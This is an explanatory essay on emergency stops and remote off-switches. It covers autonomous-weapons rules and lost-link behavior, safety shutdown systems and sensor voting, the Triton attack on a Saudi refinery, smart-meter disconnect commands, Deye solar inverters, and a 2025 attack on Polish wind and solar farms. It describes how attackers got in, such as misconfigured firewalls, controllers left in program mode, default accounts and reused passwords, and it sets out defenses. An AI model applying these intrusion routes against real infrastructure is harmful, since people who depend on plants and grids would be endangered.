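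The rule also applies only to a weapon that can't stay within its limits, and the directive has no separate rule requiring a weapon to stop if it loses its link while still within them. Jamming and degraded communications appear in the directive's definition of a failure, and designers must minimize the probability and consequences of failures. But the directive defines this as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels "while meeting mission objectives", not as eliminating the risk by never engaging. It therefore leaves most decisions about lost-link behavior to the designers and the officials who review their work.

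One indirect constraint is a special senior review, from which semi-autonomous weapons are exempt only if they have no mode in which they are designed to operate autonomously. A drone designed to choose its own targets after losing contact would therefore need the review unless another exemption applied. Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff would have to approve it before formal development, and a similar panel would have to approve it again before the military put it into use. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

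The directive requires protection against tampering and cyberattack, and clear procedures for trained operators to deactivate a weapon's functions. It does not specify what designers should do when these requirements conflict. Before a weapon enters service, reviewers must also check that technicians can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behavior. Reprogramming is useful for the next flight, but it may not help with a drone that is already in the air and out of contact.

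Critics have focused on the broader requirement that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that neither this version nor the 2012 one makes clear what level is appropriate or who decides. An official could argue that choosing the target and setting a time limit was an appropriate level of judgment, even if no one could recall the drone after launch, and nothing in the text clearly rules that out.

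The 2023 text may no longer be in force. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 5, 2026) ordered an update within 90 days, by September 3, and annual reviews after that. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as still pending.

A January 2026 Pentagon memo on AI apparently dropped the requirement for human judgment, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026). In June, however, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defense bill that would write the requirement into law, as Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reported.

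The White House memorandum calls for military AI that is "steerable" and "controllable". It also orders agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. That requirement treats a supplier's off-switch as a vulnerability, which is reasonable if the government is the only legitimate controller. But it also means that if the military lost control of a system, the manufacturer could not disable it on its own initiative.

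### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular types of arms. A group of government experts, the GGE on LAWS, has been drafting possible rules. Its *Rolling text* (December 2025) would prohibit the use of lethal autonomous weapons if users cannot anticipate and limit their effects in an attack as the laws of war require. It also says states should keep human judgment and control through measures such as restricting the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements.

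The draft calls on states to ensure that they can deactivate a weapon in a timely manner "and/or" that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralize itself. "And" would require every weapon to have a way for a person to stop it, while "or" would allow a weapon beyond recall to comply by destroying itself after an hour. A built-in timer has an advantage over the destruct links that American commanders refused to put on nuclear missiles, because it needs no radio command that an enemy could steal. But it can only end the weapon's mission at a time that somebody chose in advance.

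The group adopted its final report on September 4, 2026, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) judged the report a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty but said it understated the progress states had made.

At a conference that ended on November 21, 2026, the treaty's members did not agree to start those negotiations. They gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to work out an international instrument, and postponed deciding whether it would be binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, under a rule that requires consensus. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia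 argued that existing law already covers these weapons. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called the compromise a significant step forward. The Red Cross said it regretted the result.

### Is a weapon beyond recall under human control?

Much of the disagreement is about when people must exercise control. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye's delegation told the expert group that references to human control should not be read as requiring constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. It accepted autonomous functions that stay within mission parameters a person has already authorized. On this view, a commander who sets tight limits on time, area and targets before launch has exercised control, and it matters little whether anyone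 can communicate with the weapon afterwards.

There are good reasons to rely on limits set before launch when a drone can't be recalled. Armies have long used weapons that nobody can recall, such as artillery shells, and a jammer can't easily remove these limits because the weapon needs no link to obey them. A time limit needs only a working clock, and nobody can extend it after launch. An area limit is weaker because the weapon has to know its position, and an enemy may be faking its navigation signals. A limit on the number of engagements caps the damage from one faulty weapon, but a hundred weapons with the same fault could each reach that limit.

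The opposing view is that a person who cannot stop an attack does not meaningfully control it. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) asks for an explicit ban on systems that inherently lack meaningful human control. The International Committee of the Red Cross places more emphasis on whether users can foresee and limit a weapon's effects. In a working paper for the experts' August session, the ICRC (2026) supported a ban on using weapons that fail this test, along with specific measures for human judgment and control. Both standards become harder to meet the longer a weapon operates out of contact, though neither requires every weapon to be recallable.

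The strongest argument for being able to recall a drone is that the situation can change after launch. Civilians may arrive, or soldiers may surrender. The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one. An operator who has lost the link cannot do so, and may never see the evidence that the target is not military.

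How much this matters depends mainly on how long the weapon is out of reach. Suppose that events that would make a commander call off the attack happen independently in the target area, on average once every *m* minutes. The chance of at least one during *t* minutes out of contact is 1 − e^(−*t*/*m*). If *m* is 60, the chance is about half a percent for the drone that nobody can stop for its last 20 seconds, about 39 percent for a weapon that searches for half an hour, and about 86 percent for one that searches for two hours. These numbers are only illustrative, and not every such event would lead to a wrongful attack, because the weapon might ignore the new arrivals or find no target. But they suggest that an argument that works for a shell or a homing drone applies much less well to a weapon that hunts for hours.

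A rule requiring a recall link would also have to specify what the weapon does when the enemy jams the link. Armies that expect jamming will be reluctant to accept a rule that makes the weapon give up its attack. One plausible compromise would let a weapon finish an attack on a target that a person had already selected, within a short time limit, but require it to stop searching for new targets when it loses contact. An enemy could still end the search by jamming the link, and some militaries would find that unacceptable.

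## Safety shutdown systems in process plants

A drone that gives up its attack when it loses contact lets an enemy stop it by jamming. Designers of refineries and chemical plants usually accept a similar weakness in their shutdown systems. If a cable breaks or the power fails, the plant stops, because the designers would rather lose some production than risk an explosion.

The equipment that stops the plant is called a *safety instrumented system*. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) cites it as an established kind of kill switch. In 2017, hackers got into several of these systems at a plant in Saudi Arabia and were discovered because of their own programming mistakes.

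### How a plant shuts itself down

A plant's ordinary control system keeps temperatures, pressures and flows where the operators want them. The safety system is separate, and normally has its own sensors, valves and logic controller (a small, specialized computer). For example, if the pressure in a reactor rises above a set limit, the sensors signal this to the logic controller, which cuts the current to an electromagnet that holds the reactor's feed valve open. A spring then pushes the valve shut, which stops the flow into the reactor so that the pressure can fall.

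The spring needs no power, so the valve also closes if the controller fails or somebody cuts the cable. A cooling-water valve usually opens when it loses power. Each valve moves to its safer position when the signal disappears.

The Saudi plant used Triconex safety controllers, made by the French company Schneider Electric. A 2019 E&E News investigation described them as "designed to act, not to warn". They do not wait for a person to approve a shutdown, so a missing operator or a forgotten password cannot delay one. *HatMan* (2019), a report by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, adds that safety controllers often have several main processors and check themselves for faults. Their designers also try to make them fail predictably, so that engineers can plan for the worst case.

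False stops still do harm, because a plant can lose days of production and restarting it can be more dangerous than running it. The 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 people, happened while workers were restarting a unit.

### How sensors vote

A single faulty sensor could cause either a missed stop or a false one, so engineers often install several and have the controller count their votes. Each sensor and its wiring form a channel. Let *p* be the probability that a channel fails to signal a needed stop, and *q* the probability that it falsely signals a stop during a fixed period, such as a year. Assume for now that the channels fail independently.

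With one-of-two voting, the plant stops if either channel signals a stop. It misses a needed stop only if both channels miss it, which has probability *p*². A false stop happens if at least one channel signals falsely, which has probability 1 − (1 − *q*)², or 2*q* − *q*².

Two-of-two voting stops the plant only if both channels signal a stop. An error in either channel can now cause a missed stop, with probability 2*p* − *p*², but a false stop requires errors in both and has probability *q*².

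With two-of-three voting, the plant misses a stop if at least two channels miss. Exactly two can miss in three ways, each with probability *p*²(1 − *p*), and all three miss with probability *p*³, so the total probability is 3*p*² − 2*p*³. By the same counting, the probability of a false stop is 3*q*² − 2*q*³.

If *p* and *q* are both 0.01, the results are:

| Voting | Missed stop | False stop |
|---|---|---|
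| One channel | 1% | 1% |
| One of two | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Two of two | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Two of three | 0.0298% | 0.0298% |

Adding a second channel makes either missed shutdowns or false shutdowns much rarer, but makes the other almost twice as common. With a third channel and two-of-three voting, both are about 34 times rarer than with a single channel. Morris had only one signal to use when he wrote his worm, so he could only reduce one kind of failure by increasing the other. Extra sensors can reduce both because they supply new evidence. But two-of-three voting misses about three times as many necessary shutdowns as one-of-two voting, so a designer who fears an explosion far more than an outage may reasonably prefer one-of-two.

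### Shared faults and attackers

Real channels do not fail independently. One technician may calibrate all three sensors wrongly, ice may block all three tubes leading to them, or the sensors may all run the same faulty software.

Suppose that 5 percent of each channel's misses come from causes that affect every channel at once. These shared causes alone make the system miss 0.05 percent of needed stops. Independent failures add about 0.027 percent under two-of-three voting, for a total of about 0.077 percent, more than two and a half times the figure in the table. Adding a fourth or fifth sensor of the same type would never bring the total below 0.05 percent. Engineers can reduce the shared failures by using sensors of different makes, or by measuring temperature as well as pressure.

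Voting gives some protection against an attacker who controls only one of three channels. If the attacker keeps that channel silent, the other two must both signal a stop to shut the plant down, and the plant misses 1.99 percent of needed stops. If the attacker makes the channel signal a stop constantly, either of the others can shut the plant down, and the chance of a false stop rises to 1.99 percent.

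An attacker who reprograms the controller that counts the votes can make it ignore all of them. The attacker can also time the failure for when the plant needs to stop, so the failure is no longer random. Engineers then learn very little from multiplying small probabilities together, because the risk depends on how likely someone is to get into the controller.

### The Triton attack

The Saudi plant was Petro Rabigh, a refinery and petrochemical complex on the Red Sea. Idaho National Laboratory's *Triton Malware Attack Against Petro Rabigh* (2022) concludes that hackers had entered its office network by May 2017, through a badly configured firewall. From there they reached the plant's control network, then a workstation that engineers used to program the safety system, and finally the Triconex controllers. The malware they put on the controllers became known as Triton.

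On June 2 the hackers accidentally shut down one controller, and the refinery stopped for a week. Schneider Electric's specialists tested the controller at the plant and in their laboratory but, according to E&E News, found nothing very unusual. The refinery blamed a mechanical fault and restarted. The hackers kept their access for another two months.

At 7:43 p.m. on August 4, six controllers started a safety shutdown. Engineers in the control room saw nothing wrong on their screens or on the plant floor. This time the company looked harder and found the malware.

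The second outage lasted ten days and cost about $938,000 in lost revenue, by Idaho National Laboratory's estimate. That seems low for a complete shutdown, since the company's annual sales of more than $9 billion average roughly $25 million a day. E&E News reported that only part of the complex went offline, which may explain some of the difference.

The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) attributes the August shutdown to bugs in the malware. According to FireEye, the security firm that investigated the attack, the controllers shut the plant down when a check comparing program code between their redundant processors failed (quoted in ITPro's *TRITON malware threatens industrial machinery with physical damage*). The check, a protection against faulty hardware, had therefore exposed an attack. If the hackers had made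 fewer mistakes, the check might have passed and the plant might have kept running with a compromised safety system.

The hackers probably did not mean to stop the plant, and apparently wanted to be able to prevent a necessary shutdown. TechTarget quotes FireEye as noting that they could have stopped the plant simply by sending a halt command. FireEye had "moderate confidence" that they caused the shutdown by accident while developing a way to do physical damage. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* (2022) describes an indictment that similarly alleges they designed Triton to keep the safety systems from working while everything appeared normal.

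Disabling a safety system does not by itself cause an accident. An alert from the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security quotes American analysts as saying that safety systems "do not directly control the process". To cause an accident, the hackers would also have had to make the plant malfunction or wait for a malfunction. CISA thought it very likely that somebody had developed a second component to cause one, but nobody had found it. E&E News reported that the hackers had also breached the plant's control system, so they may have been close to being able to do both.

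The US government attributes Triton to a Russian state research institute that supports the country's armed forces. The indictment charges an employee of the institute, Evgeny Gladkikh, but no court has tested the allegations.

The June shutdown could have exposed the hackers two months earlier, but it looked like an ordinary fault to the engineers. The more often a plant stops for no good reason, the more natural it becomes for operators to restart it without suspecting an attack. Apart from their cost, false stops can therefore make a later missed stop more likely.

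The company also struggled to regain control of its network. When its security team changed passwords and began sending login codes by text message, the hackers changed the phone numbers on file so that the codes went to them.

### The key switch

Each Triconex controller has a switch that an engineer turns with a physical key. The controller accepts new software when the switch is in the "PROGRAM" position. Engineers should turn the key to "RUN" once they have finished.

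Triton could install itself only on a controller whose switch was in the "PROGRAM" position, according to ICS-CERT's *Schneider Electric Triconex Tricon (Update B)*, a US government advisory. Somebody had left at least six controllers in that position, perhaps so that engineers could make the next change without walking to the cabinet. If none of the switches had been set to "PROGRAM", the malware would have failed at its last step, even though the hackers had already got through every network defense.

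Turning the keys back later would not have shut the hackers out. CISA found that once Triton was on a controller, the malware accepted their commands whatever the key's position. A full reset would have cleared it from the controller's memory, but resetting a safety controller normally means stopping the process it protects.

Even so, the key is a good example of tamper resistance that does not obstruct a shutdown. It controls who can change the program, but the plant can shut itself down without it. An engineer who loses the key cannot correct a mistake in the program, which could be serious. The codes on nuclear weapons are different because they control whether the weapon can be used at all.

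Software can also check who is making a change, but this protects less well against a hacker in another country than a key that someone must turn by hand in a cabinet in Saudi Arabia. Newer Triconex controllers can require a digital signature on new programs, which CISA considered a stopgap at best. The signing certificates are on the engineers' workstation, so an attacker who controls the workstation can use them too.

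The FBI and ICS-CERT both recommend locking the cabinets, showing operators an alarm whenever a key is in the "PROGRAM" position, and keeping safety systems on isolated networks. For programs that need data from the safety system, the FBI suggests a one-way gateway, which lets readings out but no commands in. The gateway also keeps the plant's own engineers from reprogramming the controllers remotely. They may have to travel to the plant to fix a fault, but the automatic shutdown does not depend on them.

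### When a password delays an emergency action

The safety system is a last resort. Operators try to deal with a problem before it reaches the shutdown limit, for example by opening a vent or starting a pump. They usually do this through the ordinary control system, whose consoles may have passwords.

Suppose a console locks for fifteen minutes after five wrong passwords. An attacker can then make at most 480 guesses a day, instead of 86,400 at one per second. But an operator who mistypes the password five times while alarms are sounding is also locked out. An attacker can also enter five wrong passwords deliberately to keep operators out during an attack.

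A ten-second delay after each wrong password would be much safer than the long lockout. It allows up to 8,640 guesses a day, but a random password of eight lowercase letters has about 209 billion possibilities, so trying them all would take tens of thousands of years. The long lockout is useful mainly where passwords are easy to guess, and stronger passwords give much the same protection without shutting out the operator. MITRE's *Account Use Policies* (2019), part of a public catalog of defenses against hacking, recommends lockouts but advises plants to consider how they might affect safety and availability.

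### What the security standards require

IEC 62443 is a series of international standards for securing industrial control systems. Its part on system requirements, IEC's *Industrial communication networks* (2013), has a clause on supporting "essential functions", which include the plant's safety functions and the operators' ability to see and control the process. Under the standard, login checks must not hinder emergency actions. The standard generally calls for a limit on failed logins, but its guidance makes an exception for consoles where operators may have to respond immediately. It makes a similar exception to locking screens after inactivity.

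A console without these locks needs other protection, and the standard allows plants to use physical security, background checks on staff and regular audits. An operator may not have to log in if only authorized people can enter the control room. The guard at the door then checks operators' identities hours before anyone needs to act.

The conflict is greatest at the highest of the standard's four security levels. A system at that level must be able to require more than a password from every human user, and to require two people to approve actions that could seriously affect the process. Requiring a second approval makes sense for a change to a safety limit, which can wait, but it would prevent a lone operator from making an emergency stop. The standard also allows a supervisor to override a user's permissions temporarily, but this helps only if a supervisor is available.

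ELOT's *EN IEC 62443-4-2:2019/prAA:2026* (2026), a draft European amendment, would modify the clause on essential functions in the part of the IEC 62443 series that covers individual components.

The main guide in the United States is NIST SP 800-82, *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security*, now in its third revision (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023). It explains how to secure industrial equipment while respecting its need for performance, reliability and safety. In ordinary office security, locking an account is usually the cautious choice, but locking an operator out of a chemical reactor could be more dangerous than leaving the account open.

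The 2016 edition of IEC 61511, the standard for safety instrumented systems in process plants, requires an assessment of the security risks to the safety system. It also requires a manual way to operate the final valves independently of the logic controller, such as an emergency stop button, unless the plant's safety specification provides otherwise. At Petro Rabigh, such a button could have bypassed the compromised controllers.

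### The case for hard-wired stops

A hard-wired emergency stop has its own electrical circuit. Pressing the button breaks the circuit, the valve loses current and a spring closes it. No software runs between the button and the valve, so an attacker cannot block the shutdown by reprogramming a controller or flooding a network with traffic.

ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery* (2015), sets out how emergency stops should work. It covers machines rather than whole plants, but many of its principles apply to both. A single human action must trigger the stop. The stop must be available at all times and override every other function, without impairing protections such as fire suppression. The machine must then stay stopped until someone resets the button, and resetting it must not restart the machine. The 2015 edition is still current, although ISO began a periodic review of it in October 2025.

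The stop button requires no code, so anyone who can reach it can use it, including a disgruntled employee. Someone on a busy factory floor may also press it by accident. A cover can prevent accidents, but the design largely accepts the risk of a malicious stop. This is reasonable because the attacker has to be there in person and can stop only the equipment connected to that button. Frankel's critics, by contrast, feared that someone could steal a code and use it to destroy missiles across a whole arsenal.

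ISO also requires a design that lets people press the button without first considering what will happen, so the designer has to consider it in advance. Closing a valve while a pump is still running could burst a pipe, so the circuit may have to stop the pump first. Simple relays can handle a short sequence like this, but a large plant may need a longer one, which requires a larger circuit that is harder to build and check. The standard exempts machines where an emergency stop would not reduce the risk, which is sensible because a button is of little use if there is no safe state to reach.

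Wiring is also expensive over long distances, and a broken wire causes a false stop if the circuit fails safely. The wiring can stop only what the designers connected to it.

The more serious limitation is that an operator has to know when to press the button. Suppose the automatic system misses 0.077 percent of needed stops, as in the earlier example, and an operator with a hard-wired button independently misses one in ten. Together they miss only about 0.008 percent. But an attacker who disables the automatic system may also falsify the readings on the operator's screen. If the operator then misses nine emergencies in ten, the button prevents only a tenth of the accidents the attacker could cause.

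The button is therefore much more useful alongside gauges that do not depend on the same network. Plants also have mechanical protections that work without an operator or a signal, such as spring-loaded relief valves, which open when the pressure in a vessel gets too high. Hackers cannot reprogram the spring, but the valve protects only against excess pressure, and only up to the flow its designers expected.

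## Remote off-switches in the electricity grid

Smart electricity meters contain an off-switch that the electricity company operates by sending a command over a network. Anyone who gained control of those commands, even from abroad, could cut off millions of homes at once. An emergency stop button on a factory wall is protected from hackers abroad because someone has to be there to press it.

Anderson and Fuloria, computer security researchers at the University of Cambridge, raised this problem in *Who Controls the off Switch?* (2010), as utilities were starting to install hundreds of millions of these meters. Britain alone planned to replace 47 million gas and electricity meters, according to *Who controls the off switch?* (2010), a Light Blue Touchpaper blog post announcing the paper.

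### Why utilities wanted the switch

Utilities wanted remote switches mainly for customers who did not pay. A British company normally had to get a court order and send a team to replace the customer's meter with a prepayment meter, which supplies electricity only after it has been paid for. A remote switch let the company turn any meter into a prepayment meter from its office. The company could also offer cheaper tariffs to customers who accepted interruptions, and share out power cuts among customers during a shortage.

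A year later, Anderson and Fuloria reported in their survey *Smart meter security* that prepayment in South Africa had cut the cost of collecting payments from about 10 percent of turnover to about 5 percent.

Getting a court order and sending a truck was slow and expensive, but it also protected customers. A judge had to approve each case, and a crew could visit only a few homes a day, so nobody could have used this procedure to cut off a city. The remote switch removed the judge and the crew from the process, which made disconnection cheaper for the utility but also easier for an attacker.

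### What an attacker could do with it

An attacker who wanted to black out a country used to have to damage power stations, transmission lines or substations, which their owners were defending increasingly well. With the meters in place, an attacker might instead steal the cryptographic keys that authenticate commands, or tamper with the software updates that utilities send to the meters. Anderson and Fuloria add that a modern meter can accept as many as 200 instructions, which may interact in ways its designers did not foresee.

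A mistake in one model of meter affects every home that has it. Customers in Soweto discovered that their prepayment meters gave them the maximum credit whenever the voltage fell to between 160 and 180 volts. Some threw chains over the 11,000-volt supply lines to lower the voltage. The utility had to replace 55,000 meters. A similar flaw in the disconnection software could leave customers without electricity.

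In *When Smart Meters get Hacked*, the engineer Nick Hunn describes an attack that needs no stolen keys, in which a rogue programmer at a meter manufacturer could add code that disconnects the meter at a chosen time. In *Squirrels, Grid Security and a Stuffed Rudd*, Hunn argues that turning a million meters off together would seriously damage the grid, and that turning them all on again a few days later would do even more. Grid operators have to match generation to consumption from one second to the next, and they would not know how much power the returning homes would draw.

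If the attack also disabled the meters, somebody would have to visit each home. Anderson and Fuloria thought this might take a year or more, and that the government would probably let any competent electrician bypass dead meters in the meantime. Their estimate is plausible, since 5,000 technicians who each replaced 20 meters a day would need 260 working days, or about a year, to cover 26 million homes.

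### Local override and shared control

The remedies in the 2010 paper included local override and shared control, according to The Register's *Smart meters pose hacker kill-switch risk, warn boffins* (2010). A local override would let someone at the meter restore the supply without waiting for a command. Under shared control, no organization could order a disconnection alone, so an attacker would have to break into at least two.

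Local override would be the better protection against a mass attack because it works even if the attacker has every key. But it conflicts with the switch's main purpose, which is to cut off customers who haven't paid, because they could use the override too. A utility might accept an override that recorded the electricity used and billed for it later, though it would then have to collect the debt as it did before remote switches. Shared control avoids this problem but doesn't help if an attacker has compromised both organizations or if the malicious code is in the meter itself.

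Anderson and Fuloria's later survey applies the same idea to the gateways that would control household appliances. Germany wanted to make these gateways highly secure, but Anderson and Fuloria preferred to let people switch a gateway off by hand until its maker had fixed it, because a device that people can do without is a much less attractive target.

### How Britain protects the disconnect command

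In Britain, one licensed company, the Data Communications Company (DCC), carries messages to and from the meters. DCC's *Britain’s secure smart meter network* describes a closed network, separate from the internet, with two layers of encryption. The first technical specification for the meters already required them to authenticate the source of commands, according to a UK government consultation response. Independent laboratories also test the equipment before the National Cyber Security Centre certifies it, according to Smart Energy Code Company's *Security Characteristics Modifications*.

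A command that can cut off a home needs a digital signature from the energy supplier and a cryptographic code from the DCC, and the meter checks both. Control is shared because a hacker who broke into the DCC could not forge the supplier's signature, and one who broke into the supplier would still have to get the command through the DCC.

The time it takes to check a digital signature matters little when a utility disconnects a customer over an unpaid bill, but it matters much more inside a substation, where protective devices may have only 4 milliseconds to pass a message. Anderson and Fuloria write that a proposed standard would have required a signature on each of these messages, although ordinary hardware needed tens of milliseconds to create and check one. Manufacturers said they could not comply. Anderson and Fuloria doubted that the signatures were needed, since anyone who could tap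 that network could also reach the equipment and operate it by hand.

Signatures do not stop an attacker who signs commands using the supplier's own systems, so the British system also limits the number of commands. Suppliers and the DCC set thresholds for how many commands they expect in a given period, and the DCC holds any above the threshold until the supplier confirms them.

Suppose a supplier with 5 million customers has a threshold of 500 disconnections a day. An intruder who controlled the supplier's systems but could not raise the threshold would need 10,000 days, or about 27 years, to disconnect everyone. If the supplier noticed after two days, the intruder would have cut off at most 1,000 homes. In general, an intruder who can send *r* commands a day for *d* days can disconnect at most *rd* homes, so a lower threshold and faster detection both limit the damage.

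The threshold works well for unpaid bills because a supplier seldom has to disconnect many people on the same day. But sharing out power cuts might require turning off a million homes within an hour. The supplier would then need an exception, which an attacker would also try to obtain. A similar limit on the Xerox worm's emergency stop would have been a mistake, because the researchers needed every copy to stop at once.

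The limit also has to be somewhere the attacker cannot change it. A threshold at the DCC would not stop Hunn's rogue programmer, whose code would already be in the meters and need no command. It might help if a different team built a delay into the meter, so that it warned the household a day before cutting the power, but the software update that carried the rogue code could also remove the delay.

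### The Deye inverters

Solar panels have a remote off-switch too. They produce direct current, and a device called an inverter converts it to the alternating current that homes and the grid use. If the inverter stops, the panels supply nothing. Manufacturers usually connect inverters to the internet to monitor them and update their software.

In November 2024, inverters in some American homes stopped working and displayed a message telling their owners to contact the dealer. The inverters carried the brand of their Chinese manufacturer, Deye, which also supplies hardware and software to the American brand Sol-Ark. Sellers other than Sol-Ark had imported these units.

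Deye told heise online's *Photovoltaics* that it had not controlled the devices remotely. It said its inverters regularly check whether they are authorized, and that a few had failed the check and shown a message without anyone's involvement. Deye said the check is meant to prevent the use of models without American safety certification. EG4 Electronics (2024), which sells competing inverters, noted that the messages referred to exclusivity agreements. That suggests a commercial motive, though Deye may have had both reasons. Sol-Ark said it had no control over Deye's actions and offered the affected households replacements at a reduced price.

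Borncity's *Deye deactivates solar inverters in USA, UK and Pakistan* reports that the inverters without an internet connection kept working. If this is right, Deye's check differed from a lease, which would have stopped an inverter that could no longer renew its permission. These inverters apparently stopped only after contact with a server. An owner could keep one running by disconnecting it from the internet, but would lose monitoring and software updates. Deye denied the blog's claim that inverters outside the United States had also stopped.

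Whatever the motive, Deye had built inverters that could be stopped without the owner's agreement. Hackers might have been able to use its systems too. *60 Hurts per Second*, a report by the security firm Bitdefender, described flaws in the management platforms of Deye and another company, Solarman. Together, the platforms covered about 195 gigawatts of solar capacity, which Bitdefender estimated to be a fifth of the world's solar output.

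In 2025, Reuters reported that people examining Chinese inverters had found communication devices missing from the product documents. A hidden radio could let someone reach the inverter without passing through the owner's firewall. But PV Tech's *‘Rogue’ devices found in Chinese solar inverters raises cybersecurity alarm in Europe* noted that the sources did not name the manufacturers or say how many products had the devices. Without those details, it is hard to tell a deliberate back door from a spare part that nobody listed. The ordinary internet connection is the better-established risk, since its existence is not disputed.

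### Who may switch off an inverter?

At least four parties can reasonably claim to be an inverter's legitimate controller. The owner paid for it and loses electricity when it stops. The grid operator may need to reduce the inverter's output when there is more solar power than the grid can use. The manufacturer may learn of a defect that could start a fire. The state is responsible for preventing blackouts and may not want a foreign company to be able to cause one.

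The owner's claim is strongest for a single inverter, because stopping it affects hardly anyone else, and weaker when millions of inverters could stop together. Europe has more than 200 gigawatts of Chinese-made inverter capacity, according to *EU curbs on Chinese inverters risk slowing solar rollout over security fears*, a June 2026 Reuters analysis by Abnett, Twidale and Chestney. The continental grid keeps enough fast reserve to cover a sudden loss of about 3 gigawatts. If the Chinese-made inverters were running at half their capacity, switching off 3 percent of them would use up the whole reserve.

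The parties also need different powers. A grid operator usually needs to lower output temporarily, and a manufacturer needs to send updates, but neither normally needs to disable a customer's inverter permanently. Even a safety defect may not require that. When German authorities found that some small Deye inverters lacked a protective relay, Deye supplied a separate box containing one. This was slower than switching the inverters off remotely, and would have been too slow if the defect had been causing fires.

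Removing the manufacturer's off-switch would prevent another Deye dispute, but a manufacturer that can install updates without anyone's approval could still turn inverters off, because an update can change almost anything an inverter does. Requiring the owner's approval would prevent this, though many owners would probably approve any update without checking it, or ignore updates and leave security flaws unfixed.

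### What governments had done by late 2026

Lithuania has gone furthest in restricting remote off-switches themselves. It began limiting remote control of inverters in May 2025 and extended the rules to existing installations a year later, according to the International Energy Agency's commentary *Inverter supply chains and cybersecurity* (2026). Some existing plants will need new equipment to comply.

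The European Union has concentrated on who makes the inverters. In April 2026 the European Commission barred EU-funded projects from using inverters from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, which it considers high-risk. The rule was to apply from November to projects connected to the grid and from April 2027 to others, according to S&P Global's *EU PV, storage inverter funding ban could reflect shift toward clean energy* (2026). Investors and the renewable energy industry asked for a delay, but the Commission kept its November 1 deadline, as Euronews' *EU rejects calls to delay phase-out of Chinese power inverters* (2026) reported.

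The ban doesn't affect inverters already installed, and new ones will still have a remote connection, because European manufacturers have access to their products too. It mainly transfers control of the off-switch to companies that European governments trust more. That may be worth doing if the main fear is an order from Beijing, but it offers less protection against criminals who break into a manufacturer's network.

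The cost of avoiding high-risk suppliers seems modest. The IEA estimates that it adds just under 2 percent to the cost of a large solar project, though around 20 percent for some small systems. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie expects 3 percent fewer solar and storage installations in the EU between 2027 and 2030, according to *EU restrictions on inverters could cut European solar deployment* (2026). *EU expert group urges curbs on high-risk solar suppliers* (2026) reported that in October an expert group advised the Commission to go further and restrict high-risk suppliers in every part of the market, including plug-in panels.

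The United States stopped approving new models of foreign-made inverters on July 28, 2026. The Federal Communications Commission's notice, *Addition of Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026), lists foreign firms' potential ability to turn the inverters off as one reason. China's commerce ministry called the measure discriminatory and threatened countermeasures, according to Xinhua's *China says U.S. FCC's "Covered List" expansion discriminates against Chinese products* (2026).

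Three weeks later, the FCC (2026) narrowed the rule to inverters that work in parallel with the public grid and can communicate with other devices. The Pentagon had advised that failures of off-grid inverters have only local effects. Companies may still sell models the FCC had already approved, according to Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026). The FCC also lets the manufacturers of those models keep sending updates that protect consumers. This is sensible because blocking the updates would leave known flaws open to hackers, but it also preserves the channel the government fears a foreign manufacturer could misuse.

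### The attack on Poland

On December 29, 2025, in cold and snowy weather, hackers attacked at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, one of Poland's national cybersecurity teams, describes how they got in. Each farm connects to the grid at a substation, which usually has no staff. A firewall there also handled remote logins and required only a password. Companies in the industry commonly use the same password at several sites, so one stolen password may have given the attackers access to many of them.

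The hackers then damaged the equipment that connected the farms to the grid operators:

- Remote terminal units pass readings to the grid operator and carry out its commands. The hackers logged in to one make with a default account and installed corrupted software that made the units restart endlessly. On another make they deleted all the files.
- Serial device servers link older equipment to the network. The hackers reset every one they could reach, changed its password and gave it an unusable network address.
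- Protection relays detect electrical faults and isolate them. In two cases the hackers deleted files that the relays needed, and the relays shut down and could not restart.
- Some of the computers that displayed the state of the substation lost their data to a program that destroys files. Where a computer had a different password from the default, the hackers failed to get in and it survived.

The attackers also reset the firewalls, which erased evidence and slowed repairs. Some terminal units could have checked the digital signature on new software, but nobody had turned this feature on. The check might not have stopped the attackers anyway, because some versions had a flaw that let an attacker bypass it. The new passwords on the serial device servers also kept out the farms' own engineers.

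All the affected farms lost communication with the grid operators, who could no longer control them remotely. The farms kept generating electricity because the turbines and panels did not need new commands through the terminal units to go on working. Poland's grid remained stable, and CERT Polska concluded that it would have stayed stable even if all 30 farms had stopped.

The farms were more resilient to the attack because they kept generating after losing contact with their operators. If they had been programmed to stop when they lost contact, the hackers could have shut down all 30 just by destroying the terminal units. But the operators could no longer reduce the farms' output remotely. If a line had become overloaded, they might have had to send someone through the snow, or disconnect a whole farm from their own end of the line even if they only needed it to produce less. They did not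 need to do either that day.

The damaged relays were a more direct danger. Like the safety controllers that Triton attacked, they exist to act when something goes wrong. A farm can generate normally without a working relay, but if a fault occurs, other equipment has to isolate it.

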